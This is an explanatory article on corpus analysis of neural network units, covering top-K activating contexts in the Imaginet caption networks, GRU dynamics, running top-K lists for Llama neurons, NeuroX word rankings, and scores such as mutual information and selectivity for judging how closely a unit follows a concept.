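# Corpus analysis of units in neural language models: finding which input patterns activate them

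## Units, activations and the question corpus analysis asks

Corpus analysis is a way to find out what the individual parts of a trained neural network respond to. An analyst runs a large body of text (a corpus) through the network and records the number that each internal part, or unit, outputs at every word. The analyst then sorts those numbers to find the passages where a given unit responded most strongly. If one unit's strongest passages all end in "his", "her" or "their", the analyst concludes that the unit detects possessive pronouns.

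The method exists because nobody assigns these roles to units. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions, but it doesn't label the weights. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, applied the method to networks that read image captions, and openly stated its assumption that a high activation marks something important. Most of the argument about corpus analysis concerns that assumption. A list of passages that strongly activate a unit is easy to produce and read, but also easy to overinterpret.

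### From words to hidden states

A language model is a network that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Some models work with characters or fragments of words instead, so the item a model reads at one step is called a token. Because networks compute with numbers, the model first replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It looks up this vector in a table called the embedding matrix, where each token has its own column. In the caption-reading network from *Learning language through pictures* (Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi, 2015), each column holds 1,024 numbers, all learned in training.

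The embedding of "dog" is the same in "the black dog" and in "dog food", but the hidden state differs. The hidden state is a vector that a recurrent network updates as it reads a text one token at a time, computing each new value from the current token's embedding and the previous state. The state after the third word therefore depends on all three words and their order. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described this feedback as a dynamic memory.

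Later recurrent networks added gates that control how much of the old state survives. In the gated recurrent unit, or GRU (the "unit" in that name means the whole mechanism, not a unit in the sense used here), each dimension of the hidden state follows the rule

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the dimension's value after the previous word, $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate value that the network computes from the current word and the previous state, and $z_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1, also computed afresh at every word. Suppose a dimension stands at 4 after "broccoli" and the candidate at the next word is 0. With the gate at 0.1 the new value is 3.6, so most of the response to "broccoli" is still there one word later. With the gate at 0.9 it drops to 0.4. A high number at a given word can therefore come from something several words back, and an analyst who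 looks only at the current word will sometimes misread it.

### What counts as a unit

A unit is one dimension of a network's internal state, and its activation is its value at a given token in a given text. In a recurrent network, a unit is usually one coordinate of the hidden state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older gated design, also has a vector of memory cells, so the analyst has to specify which vector the unit belongs to.

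Convolutional networks, which researchers developed mainly for images, apply the same small filter at every position of the input. Each filter, or channel, counts as one unit, and a single image gives it a grid of activations. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examined networks whose first layer has 96 units, each with a 55-by-55 grid. Ranking whole images by a unit's activation requires first reducing each grid to one number, such as its maximum. On text, the filter slides along windows of neighbouring words.

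A transformer, the design behind current large language models, does not pass a state from word to word in this way. Each layer computes a vector for every token and mixes in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a "neuron" as the output of a single dimension of any network component and uses "unit" as a synonym. It counts 768 neurons in the output of each layer of BERT-base, an early transformer from Google, and 64 in the output of each attention head.

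A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation at every token, so an analyst can rank the text in a corpus by that activation.

In all of these designs, an activation belongs to a particular occurrence of a token, so the same word can have different activations in different contexts. Analysts therefore store each activation with its context, which is the token where they recorded it and the surrounding words they choose to look at. In a left-to-right recurrent network, only that token and the words before it can affect the activation, while in BERT the words after it can too.

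### Describing the text

In corpus analysis, a concept is a property of text that an analyst can name and check, such as "possessive pronoun" or "vehicle word". Sajjad and colleagues loosely define a concept as a group of words that belong together linguistically in some way, with examples ranging from words ending in "-ed" to names of cities. A word usually falls under several concepts. In their sample sentence about Obama receiving Netanyahu, "receives" ends in "-s", is a present-tense verb and opens a verb phrase, so a unit that activates on it could be responding to any of these three properties. An analyst needs to check more contexts to tell which.

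Some concepts are plain strings of words. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive items, so the phrase "the black dog" contains three unigrams, two bigrams ("the black" and "black dog") and one trigram. Others are grammatical. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, the journal version of the preprint, use this same phrase to show the two kinds of grammatical label they attach to every word:

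| Word | Part-of-speech tag | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|
| the | DT (determiner) | det (determiner of another word) |
| black | JJ (adjective) | amod (adjective modifying a noun) |
| dog | NN (singular noun) | root (depends on no other word) |

A part-of-speech tag gives a word's class, and a dependency label gives its relation to the word it depends on. In "the black dog", both "the" and "black" depend on "dog". A word's label changes with the sentence. In "the black dog is running", "dog" is still tagged NN, but its label becomes nsubj (nominal subject) because it now depends on "running".

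N-grams can be built from grammatical labels as well as from words. "The black dog" and "a red bus" share the dependency trigram det–amod–root, although they have no words in common. This lets an analyst test whether a unit responds to particular words or to their grammatical construction. However, the labels come from parsing software, which makes mistakes. In the preprint, Kádár and colleagues found that the parser frequently treated "zebra" in "zebra browsing" as modifying a noun, when it was the subject of a verb. Some apparent mismatches between a unit and a grammatical concept will therefore be labeling errors.

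### Concept search and neuron search

Concept search, as Sajjad and colleagues call it, starts with a unit and looks for the concept it detects. Neuron search starts with a concept and looks for the units that detect it. These are different questions, although both methods rely on the co-occurrence of high activations with some property of the text.

Concept search and neuron search can give different results for the same unit. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 possessive pronouns, and a unit's 20 strongest contexts all end in one. Concept search would clearly link the unit to possessive pronouns. But if the unit stays near zero at the other 980, a neuron search for possessive pronouns could well rank it below a unit with a weaker but steadier response. Conversely, a unit might activate at all 1,000 pronouns but more strongly at plural nouns, in which case none of its top 20 contexts would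 end in a pronoun.

The two searches also differ in the manual work they require. For concept search, Kádár and colleagues extracted the 20 five-word contexts that most strongly activated a unit and worked out by eye what they had in common. Sajjad and colleagues call that manual step cumbersome and rate the approach low on scalability. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. One unit in the caption networks responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of travel ("other cars driving", "watches cars racing"), a pattern unlikely to appear on anyone's list of linguistic categories. Neuron search scales to thousands of units but can only find concepts that have already been labelled in the text. Probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a labelled property from a model's activations, also depend on existing labels.

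Both kinds of search score units one at a time, so they can miss a concept that several units encode jointly if no single unit tracks it well.

### Precursors

That worry predates the method. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a recurrent network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in artificial sentences such as "boys who boys chase chase boy". The vocabulary had 23 items, and nothing in the input marked a word as a noun, a plural or a subject. To see how the network handled agreement between a subject and a distant verb, Elman recorded the hidden state after every word and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural, and the difference lasted through the intervening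 clause until the main verb.

A principal component is a weighted mixture of all 70 units. Elman warned that the dimensions an analyst cares about need not line up with individual units. He also argued against the "one node/one concept" design, in which builders assigned each node a role by hand, because language is open-ended and the number of nodes is fixed. A trained network could still develop some specialised units, but his argument means that analysts can't assume single units are the right place to look, even though they are convenient.

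The practice of naming a unit from its strongest inputs came from computer vision, and Kádár and colleagues named their "top K contexts" after the top K images of Zhou and colleagues. Zhou's group ran about 200,000 images through a network trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. For each unit they took the 60 images with the highest activations, cropped each to the region that drove the response, and asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. They also added three images that did not belong, to catch careless answers. Many units in the later layers responded to objects, although the training data had labels only for scenes. In each layer, around 60 per cent of units had a name that fitted more than three quarters of their images. The rest had no clean name, even though the test looked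 only at their strongest responses.

Later vision work replaced the workers with a fixed list of concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) scores every unit against 1,825 concepts already marked in the images and labels the unit with the highest-scoring one. Even the best match can be loose. For one unit presented as an airplane detector, the area shared by the unit and the marked airplanes was only 9.0 per cent of the total area that either covered.

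The closest forerunner for text is *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015), which trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of one memory cell at a time. One cell acted as a position counter, starting high at the beginning of a line and decaying with each character until the next line break. Another switched on inside quotation marks. The quotation cell is more striking because training passed error signals back over at most 100 characters, yet the cell kept track of a quotation about 230 characters long. Memorising short stretches of text would not explain that. But the cells were hand-picked and displayed on selected passages, which shows that such cells exist but not what an arbitrary cell does. Ranking a whole corpus by each unit's activation was a way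 to investigate what every unit does.

### Imaginet

Kádár and colleagues analysed Imaginet, a network that Chrupała and colleagues had built to model how people might learn language from descriptions of what they see. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) later used the same network to compare searching a corpus for inputs that activate a unit with constructing such inputs.

Imaginet consists of two GRU networks, called pathways, that read the same caption in parallel. They share one embedding matrix but have separate hidden states. The TEXTUAL pathway is an ordinary language model that predicts the next word at every step. The VISUAL pathway predicts a vector of 4,096 numbers describing the captioned photograph, and does so only once, after the last word. A separate convolutional network, already trained on images, computes the target vector from the photograph. Because VISUAL makes its only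 prediction at the end, training pushes it to keep information relevant to the picture in its hidden state until then.

Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors. The word error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that TEXTUAL gave the correct next word. The image error is one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and the true image vector, so it is zero when the two point in the same direction. (The original version used mean squared error; Kádár and colleagues switched to cosine because they judged VISUAL by image retrieval, which compares cosines.) The word error has weight 0.1 and the image error 0.9. The image error can never exceed 2, while the word error has no upper limit, so these weights don't measure the relative importance of words and images.

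The training data are captions from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each. Kádár and colleagues analyzed the model using the captions of 5,000 held-out images, about 260,000 words. These captions cover a narrow range, mostly short descriptions of people, animals, food and vehicles, and the analysis can only detect a unit's response to patterns that occur in them.

There is evidence that the hidden states hold more than a bag of words. Chrupała and colleagues fed the model captions with the words shuffled and measured how often the right photograph ranked in the top five matches. Retrieval got substantially worse for the version trained on both tasks. It also got worse for a version trained on images alone, which had never had to predict the next word. In one example, the full model treated "kitchen" as a modifier of "utensils" in the original caption and as the main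 topic in the shuffled one.

Imaginet is useful for studying units because its two pathways receive the same captions through the same embeddings but are trained to predict different things. If their units respond to different things, the training objective is the likely reason. The comparison is imperfect because the shared embeddings let each task influence the other's inputs. For the journal version, Kádár and colleagues added a separate language model, LM, trained without images. They expected units in VISUAL to respond to meaning, and units in TEXTUAL and LM to respond to syntax.

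## Ranking a corpus by a unit's activation

To find out what individual units in VISUAL and TEXTUAL respond to, Kádár and colleagues used a procedure simple enough to do by hand on a tiny corpus. They fed each caption to the network one word at a time and stored the whole hidden state after every word. Side by side, the stored states form the activation matrix

$$M \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times n}$$

where $d$ is the number of units and $n$ is the number of tokens in the corpus. The cell $M_{it}$ holds the activation of unit $i$ at token $t$, so row $i$ is a complete record of that unit over the corpus. The analyst sorts the row from highest to lowest, keeps the first K entries and looks up the words around each one. These are the unit's top-K contexts. The last step is to read them and name what they share.

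Here is an invented example with two units and two captions:

| Token | a | girl | brushing | her | hair | a | dog | chases | his | ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unit 2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With K = 2 and a window of three words, unit 1's top contexts are "girl brushing her" and "dog chases his", which suggests that it responds to possessive pronouns. Unit 2's are "a dog" (the caption's first two words) and "a dog chases", which suggests that it responds to dogs. But both of unit 2's contexts come from a single occurrence of "dog" in one caption, because the unit's activation stayed high for the next word.

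The procedure needs only stored activations and their positions, so it also works for other recurrent networks. A network with several layers needs one matrix per layer. Kádár and colleagues expect trouble with networks that also read sentences backwards, because the backward units may be hard to interpret linguistically.

### Units in the caption networks

The preprint lists contexts for five example units in each pathway, and six of the ten units are shown below. Kádár and colleagues named the themes of the electronics and vehicle units, and the other themes are easy to infer from the words.

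| Pathway | Some of the unit's strongest contexts | Apparent theme |
|---|---|---|
| VISUAL | "and a laptop", "camera parts and", "cords and cables" | home electronics |
| VISUAL | "salad has broccoli", "with noodles corn", "bowl with meat" | salad ingredients and similar food |
| VISUAL | "two teddy bears", "teddy bears posing", "bears sitting next" | teddy bears |
| TEXTUAL | "other cars driving", "watches cars racing", "with passengers driving" | a vehicle followed by a transport verb |
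| TEXTUAL | "tomatoes on a", "food on a", "broccoli on a" | a food followed by "on a" |
| TEXTUAL | "table and ready", "cooked and ready", "tennis court waiting" | waiting or being ready |

The VISUAL contexts share a topic, and the words related to it can be anywhere in the window. The TEXTUAL contexts have a more fixed structure. For example, "broccoli on a" and "tomatoes on a" both end where the next word is likely to be something like "plate", which TEXTUAL is trained to predict. With five-word windows, Kádár and colleagues found another TEXTUAL unit that responded to descriptions of animals sticking their heads out or into something ("a dog pokes his head", "white cat sticking his head").

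These are chosen examples, and the preprint doesn't report how many units have a theme this clear. It's also unclear how the contexts were picked, because according to the text they are each unit's five strongest, but according to the table's caption they were taken from the top 20.

Naming patterns by eye is also error-prone. For another TEXTUAL unit, Kádár and colleagues write that all of the top 20 contexts consist of a preposition, a determiner and an object related to the outdoors. Of the four contexts they print for this unit, "at a baseball" and "in a baseball" roughly fit that description, but "a table covered" has no preposition and no obvious connection to the outdoors.

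Some VISUAL units kept a high activation after the word that triggered it. Using a classifier that predicts a word's dependency label from the activations, Kádár and colleagues found one such unit that helped to identify conjuncts, such as "chairs" in "tables and chairs". Most of the contexts listed for this unit stop one word before the conjunct, as in "greenery and", "the table and" and "wooden furniture and". If the unit's activation helps to label the next word, it has to stay high until the model processes that word. A unit that predicted objects of prepositions showed the same pattern, with contexts such as "several bunches of" and "has trays of".

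To see this, they plotted activations word by word for a few captions. Two units responded to words on a particular topic, and their activation stayed high to the end of the caption. Another was active for a number followed by a mention of people. The most interesting unit responded to food that appeared alongside other food. In a caption with broccoli on a plate with potatoes, its activation was modest at "broccoli", dropped over "on a", rose at "plate" and "with", and peaked at "potatoes". All 20 of its strongest five-word contexts contained several foods, as in "vegetables and meat with chopsticks".

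The activation rises at "plate" and "with", before the second food appears, so it may partly track how likely another food is, though one caption isn't enough to tell. Kádár and colleagues also searched for interesting units and plotted only captions where the unit's activation was in its top tenth. The plots are good evidence that such units exist, but we can't tell from them how common these units are or how they behave at lower activations.

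### What the journal version kept

The term "top K contexts" doesn't appear in the 2017 journal version. The method with that name and most of the examples above are in the 2016 preprint. The preprint ends its section on units with a statistical comparison of VISUAL and TEXTUAL based on mutual information, a measure of how much one can infer from a unit's activation about the kind of context it occurs in. For the journal version, Kádár and colleagues kept that comparison, added the separate language model LM to it, and reduced the discussion of individual units to a short table and one further example.

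The table has one unit per network, the one most strongly associated with sequences of three dependency labels, and lists five contexts for each:

| Network and unit | Five contexts with high activation |
|---|---|
| LM, 511 | "cookie attached to", "people sitting in", "purses sitting on", "and talks on", "desserts sitting next" |
| TEXTUAL, 735 | "male on a", "person rides a", "man carrying a", "man on a", "person on a" |
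| VISUAL, 875 | "man riding a", "man wearing a", "is wearing a", "a post next", "one person is" |

Kádár and colleagues see roughly the same construction in all three: an animate subject or root, modified by a participle or a prepositional phrase. They concede that only two of VISUAL's five contexts clearly fit. LM's seem to fit even less well, because a cookie, purses and desserts are not animate, and the parser labels "people" as the object of a preposition. But LM's contexts all end in "to", "in", "on" or "next", and in four of the five the word before that is "attached" or "sitting". The extra example, LM's unit 324, activates strongly for "people preparing", "gets ready" and "teenager preparing", a theme that is much easier to accept.

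The journal version still concludes that each network contains specialised units, although most of the direct evidence is in the preprint. Later descriptions of the method confuse the two versions. Sajjad and colleagues cite the 2017 journal article for the 20 strongest five-word contexts per unit and for the electronics and salad units, all of which come from the preprint.

### Keeping only the best K

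Storing the whole matrix is feasible for captions. A pathway with 1,000 units and a corpus of 260,000 words would need 260 million numbers, or about a gigabyte. For large language models, the matrix becomes impractical to store. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects top contexts for neurons in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. These neurons are in the model's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. Each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, for a total of 458,752. The post used 4 million segments of 128 tokens and ranked each segment by the activation at its 96th token. Even with one token per segment, the full matrix would have had 1.8 trillion cells.

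The program can avoid this by keeping a running list for each unit of only the K highest activations so far, along with their positions in the corpus. If K is 3 and a unit's list holds 7.1, 6.4 and 5.9, the program discards an activation of 5.2 on the next token. If the token after that gives 6.8, it replaces 5.9 in the list. At the end of the corpus, the list holds the same K entries that sorting the full row would have put at the top, except that ties may resolve differently.

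Memory use depends on K and the number of units, not on the length of the corpus. With K = 32, the Llama collection has about 14.7 million entries. The program saved more memory by storing each snippet's position instead of its text. The whole run took about 12 hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

Keeping only the list of top activations discards all the others. An analyst who later wants a unit's average activation, or a random sample of its moderate responses, has to run the model on the corpus again. It's better to decide what to record beforehand, since a running average takes very little computation or memory.

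### Choices that change the list

The window length determines how much text the analyst sees, but it doesn't change how much text affects the activation. "With passengers driving", from the vehicle unit, doesn't mention a vehicle, though a longer window might. EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a sparse autoencoder feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An analyst who saw only "stop" would describe the feature too broadly. Longer contexts would lead to too narrow a description if they all happened to contain "don't".

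Kádár and colleagues switched between windows of three and five words. Poerner, Roth and Schütze, in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), also compared five-word sequences. Windows have grown since then. One explanation method on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units and features, uses 24 tokens around the highest activation. The Llama collection shows 32 tokens before the ranked token and 31 after it. The later tokens can't have affected the activation, since Llama processes text from left to right, but they may indicate what the model was about to predict. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows only the target token and up to 32 tokens before it.

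One of the five contexts printed for the TEXTUAL food unit, "vegetables on a", appears twice. Some of the other lists contain strings that look like neighbouring windows of one caption, such as "and cables on" and "cables on it", or "a stunt jump" and "stunt jump in". Units that stay active over several words are especially likely to produce such repeats, as the invented dog caption showed. Five contexts may then amount to only three independent observations, which makes a theme look better supported than it is.

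Removing identical strings helps a little but doesn't catch overlapping windows. A stronger remedy is to list each sentence or passage only once. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this by ranking whole excerpts by their highest activation. The Llama collection ranks one token per segment, which has a similar effect. Neither approach removes near-copies that come from different documents.

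Choi and colleagues rank excerpts by a unit's maximum activation, so one strong response is enough to put an excerpt on the list. Averaging over the sentence gives a single response less weight as the sentence gets longer. An activation of 0.9 at one word and zero elsewhere averages 0.18 in a five-word caption and 0.03 in a thirty-word sentence. Averaging therefore suits units that respond to a topic throughout a sentence, but it obscures responses to a single pronoun. Sajjad and colleagues note that analysts commonly aggregate over words when the concept belongs to a phrase or a sentence. For some transformers, analysts can also use the vector of a special classification token that represents the whole input.

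Researchers can also average a unit's activation over all occurrences of each word. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) lists the top ten words for units of an English–French translation model. One unit's list is nine month names and "presidential". Another has "no", "not", "nothing", "neither" and similar words, plus "whether" and "appeal". Such lists are quick to read, but they don't show the sentences in which "presidential" activated the unit, so readers can't tell from the list why the word is there.

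**Negative activations.** Many units can take values below zero, which don't appear at the top of a ranking from highest to lowest. The translation model also has a unit that is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Its top contexts would all be sentence endings, so an analyst would miss that the unit tracks position throughout the sentence. Ranking by absolute value isn't much better, because it mixes sentence beginnings and endings in one list.

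In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, so it can be positive or negative. Choi and colleagues therefore keep two lists of excerpts per neuron, one for the most positive activations and one for the most negative. One neuron's most negative excerpts mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Its most positive ones include the eastern Sierra, beers from the east coast and a timestamp five hours behind Greenwich. Together, the lists suggest a contrast between west and east, which would have been hard to guess from either one alone. "East coast" would be too specific a name for the positive side, because the eastern Sierra is in California.

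K and corpus size are best chosen together. A list of 20 from 260,000 words covers the top one in 13,000, while the Llama collection's list of 32 from 4 million ranked tokens covers the top one in 125,000. Enlarging the corpus while K stays fixed therefore makes the list more extreme but not more representative. A larger or more varied corpus does give rare patterns a chance to appear. Choi and colleagues combined web text with chat logs for this reason, since their model was trained on both.

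| Source | Contexts per unit | Length shown | Text searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kádár and colleagues, preprint | 20 | 3 or 5 words | MSCOCO validation captions |
| *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* | 32 | 64 tokens | 4 million segments of educational web text |
| Choi and colleagues | 10–20 in each prompt, separately for each sign | up to 95 tokens, including a 30-token chat prefix | training share of a chat collection and 10 billion tokens of web text |
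| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | up to 10 from the top and 5 from each quartile | up to 33 tokens | about 500,000 tokens of articles |

A small corpus may not activate a unit at all. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) aimed for 250 active sparse autoencoder features per experimental condition. It sampled 300 features to reach that number for the language model Pythia, but 2,000 for the language model Apertus. Its standard list has ten sentences per feature, but a feature needed only one activating example to count as active. Some descriptions therefore rest on fewer than ten sentences, and readers should want to know which ones.

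The food unit from the preprint shows why it can help to sample contexts below the top of the ranking. Its 20 strongest contexts all contain several foods, but in the plotted caption it responds modestly to "broccoli" alone. An analyst who saw only the top 20 would probably conclude that the unit needs two foods. Some contexts from the middle of its activation range might have led to a better description, such as "food, especially with other food".

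*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested more than 500 features and found that descriptions written from top examples alone were more concise and specific but missed more of the contexts in which the feature was active. These descriptions also got worse faster as the activation fell. Choi and colleagues used only the top excerpts because earlier work had found them useful, but they sometimes saw model behaviour that depended on a neuron's lower activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

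*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten top examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. This seems a sensible default, since the top examples make a theme easy to spot and the others show how far it extends.

### Ranking words with NeuroX

Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani built several of these methods into an open-source Python toolkit, which they describe in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (2023). A function in the toolkit's corpus module takes a unit and returns a ranked list of words. The documentation describes each word's score as its contribution to the unit's overall variance, meaning how much of the spread in the unit's activations the word accounts for.

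The code in NeuroX computes something slightly different. It gathers the unit's activations over the whole corpus and finds their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a word $w$ that occurs $n_w$ times, it then calculates

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} \frac{|a_t - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

where $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$. This is the word's average distance from the unit's mean, in standard deviations. Finally the function divides every score by the largest one, so that the top word gets 1, and by default drops words that score 0.1 or less.

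This score differs from a share of variance because it is divided by $n_w$. Suppose a rare name occurs once, six standard deviations above the mean, and "not" occurs 1,000 times, always three above it. The name scores 6 and "not" scores 3, so the name ranks first. But variance adds up squared distances over all occurrences, to which the name contributes 36 and "not" contributes 9,000. The top of a NeuroX list can therefore fill up with words that occurred once or twice. The function has no setting for a minimum count, though an analyst can easily add one.

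The absolute value discards the sign. Sajjad and colleagues mention a unit in a translation model that is positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. NeuroX would put "walks" and "walked" in the same list with similar scores, and an analyst would probably conclude that the unit detects verbs. Averaging by word also discards the context, so the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" would get a middling score for "stop", because the average includes other uses, such as "bus stop". The list is a quick way to screen many units, but the analyst still has to check the signed activations and read the sentences for any unit that looks interesting.

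## Measuring how closely a unit follows a concept

A list of top contexts leaves out every occurrence of the concept that did not strongly activate the unit. It also lets analysts compare units or networks only by impression. Researchers therefore also compute a score for how closely a unit follows a concept. They have proposed several such scores, which can give different results for the same unit because they measure different things.

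In an invented corpus of 1,000 tokens, 100 are possessive pronouns. A unit's top bin, here the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest activations, holds 50 tokens, and 40 of them are possessive pronouns.

| | Possessive pronoun | Other token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top bin | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Outside it | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The top bin contains 40 contexts that end in a possessive pronoun, so the unit's 20 strongest contexts could all end in one. But if a pronoun outside that bin counts as a miss, the unit misses 60 per cent of the pronouns.

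Precision is the share of the top bin that has the concept, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that reach the top bin, 40 out of 100, or 0.40. Reading a top-K list estimates precision at a very high threshold but doesn't measure recall. Intersection over union combines precision and recall by dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one, which gives 40 out of 110, or 0.36.

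Other measures compare the overlap with what would be expected by chance. If the unit were unrelated to pronouns, about 5 of the 50 tokens in the top bin would still be pronouns. The actual count is eight times as high. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of this ratio, which is 3 bits in base 2.

Mutual information averages the same logarithm over all four cells of the table, weighted by the share of tokens in each:

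$$0.04 \times 3.00 + 0.01 \times (-2.17) + 0.06 \times (-0.66) + 0.89 \times 0.058 \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}$$

That looks tiny, but the most that any concept could share with a top bin of this size is 0.29 bits.

The weighting matters for rare items. Suppose a word occurs once in the corpus, and that occurrence lands in the top bin. This would happen by chance one time in 20, so the word's pointwise mutual information is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, which is higher than the score for 40 pronouns. Mutual information gives the word about 0.004 bits, because the word accounts for only one token in a thousand.

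### Mutual information in the caption networks

Kádár and colleagues used mutual information to test their expectation that units in TEXTUAL and LM follow syntax more closely than units in VISUAL. They cut each unit's activations into 20 bins, each with 5 per cent of the tokens. They also described the context at every token in six ways, as a unigram, bigram or trigram of either words or dependency labels. For unit $i$ and one type of context, the score is

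$$I(A_i; C) = \sum_{a} \sum_{c} p(a,c) \log \frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}$$

where $a$ runs over the 20 bins and $c$ over every context of that type, for instance every dependency trigram in the captions. So this is not a score for one concept, as in the pronoun example. It measures how much the unit's bin reveals about which trigram the network has just read, without singling out any particular trigram.

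To compare two networks, they took the median score over all units in each and computed the logarithm of the ratio of the medians. A value of zero means the medians are equal. To see how much the ratio varies, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 bootstrap replicates, which are random resamples drawn with replacement.

TEXTUAL exceeded VISUAL by much more on dependency contexts than on word contexts, and the two sets of bootstrap values did not overlap. The difference between LM and TEXTUAL was small, and the bootstrap values overlapped. These results support the original expectation reasonably well.

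However, Kádár and colleagues warn that scores are hard to compare between context types, because the types have different sets of possible values. Most word trigrams are rare, and one that occurs only once predicts its bin perfectly because it has only one activation. If every context in a corpus were unique, each unit would reach the maximum score for 20 equal bins, 4.3 bits, even if its activations were random. There are only a few dozen dependency labels, so their n-grams repeat far more often and inflate the score less. Comparing networks is safer, because both process the same captions with the same labels.

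In their introduction, Kádár and colleagues describe VISUAL as mostly sensitive to word contexts. Establishing that would require comparing VISUAL's word score with its dependency score, which they advise against. The ratios support only the claim that TEXTUAL's lead over VISUAL is larger for dependency contexts than for word contexts.

Inflation could also affect the ratios. Suppose two networks' true medians are 0.2 and 0.1, a ratio of 2. If rare trigrams add 1.5 to both, the ratio falls to about 1.06. This might partly explain the narrow gap on word trigrams. It's a less likely explanation for word unigrams, because most tokens belong to frequent words, yet the gap between word and dependency contexts appears there too.

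Mutual information also ignores direction, so a unit whose activation is reliably low on possessive pronouns can score as well as one whose activation is reliably high. This can be an advantage, since the score would detect the translation unit that tracks position in the sentence. But it makes the journal version's table of example units harder to interpret. Kádár and colleagues selected each unit by its mutual information, which depends on all 20 bins, and then printed contexts from the top of its range. If much of a unit's score came from its lower bins, those contexts would not show why it was selected. This may partly explain why VISUAL's unit 875 looks so loosely related to its supposed construction.

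### Repeating a phrase to test it

Scoring how closely a unit follows a concept requires choosing a concept first. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) found candidate concepts automatically, without a list of labels or a person reading contexts. They studied convolutional networks that read text character by character. Three of these classified texts and four translated them.

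One method averages each unit's activation over all positions in a sentence and takes the 10 training sentences with the highest averages for that unit. A parser then splits those sentences into their grammatical parts. From "John hit the balls", it produces the four words, the phrases "the balls" and "hit the balls", and the whole sentence. A second tool splits words into morphemes, such as "ball" and "s". All of these parts are candidates for the concept the unit follows.

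Na and colleagues then tested each candidate by repeating it until the text was as long as an average training sentence ("the ball the ball the ball...") and feeding that text to the network. The unit's mean activation on this text is the candidate's score, which they call the degree of alignment. The three candidates with the highest scores become the unit's concepts. For one unit in a translation network, these were "legal", "law" and "legislative". They fit most of the sentences printed for that unit, but one sentence, about the safety of animal feed, contains none of the three words.

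The method can only find concepts that are among its candidates, which are words and phrases. For one unit in a classification network, it returned phrases such as "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place", each of which occurred only once in the unit's top sentences. These phrases share a negative tone, but a tone can't be a candidate. The method found no convincing concept for another unit, whose top sentences were full of commas.

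### Selectivity

To check the concepts, Na and colleagues measured how much higher a unit's average activation is when they are present. The selectivity of unit $u$ is

$$\mathrm{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_{s} a_u(s) - \min_{s} a_u(s)}$$

where $a_u(s)$ is the unit's mean activation on training sentence $s$, $\mu_+$ is its average over a test set and $\mu_-$ its average over training sentences with none of the three concepts.

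Dividing by the range makes units with different scales comparable. Suppose one unit ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 2 on sentences with the concept and 1 on those without it. Another ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.9 with the concept and 0.1 without it. The first has the larger raw difference, 1 against 0.8, but its selectivity is only 0.1, against 0.8 for the second. However, the range depends on just two sentences, which makes the measure sensitive to outliers. A single activation of 20 would halve the first unit's selectivity even if its response to the concept hadn't changed.

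They calculated $\mu_+$ for four different test sets:

| Test set | Contents | Mean selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate | each concept repeated to average sentence length | highest, by a wide margin |
| One instance | each concept once, with no other text | intermediate |
| Inclusion | training sentences with at least one of the concepts | intermediate |
| Random | randomly chosen training sentences | lowest, near zero |

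The replicated text ranks first, but this is not very informative because the method chose these concepts for their high activations on the same text. The ranking does show that repeating a concept raises the activation above that of a single instance.

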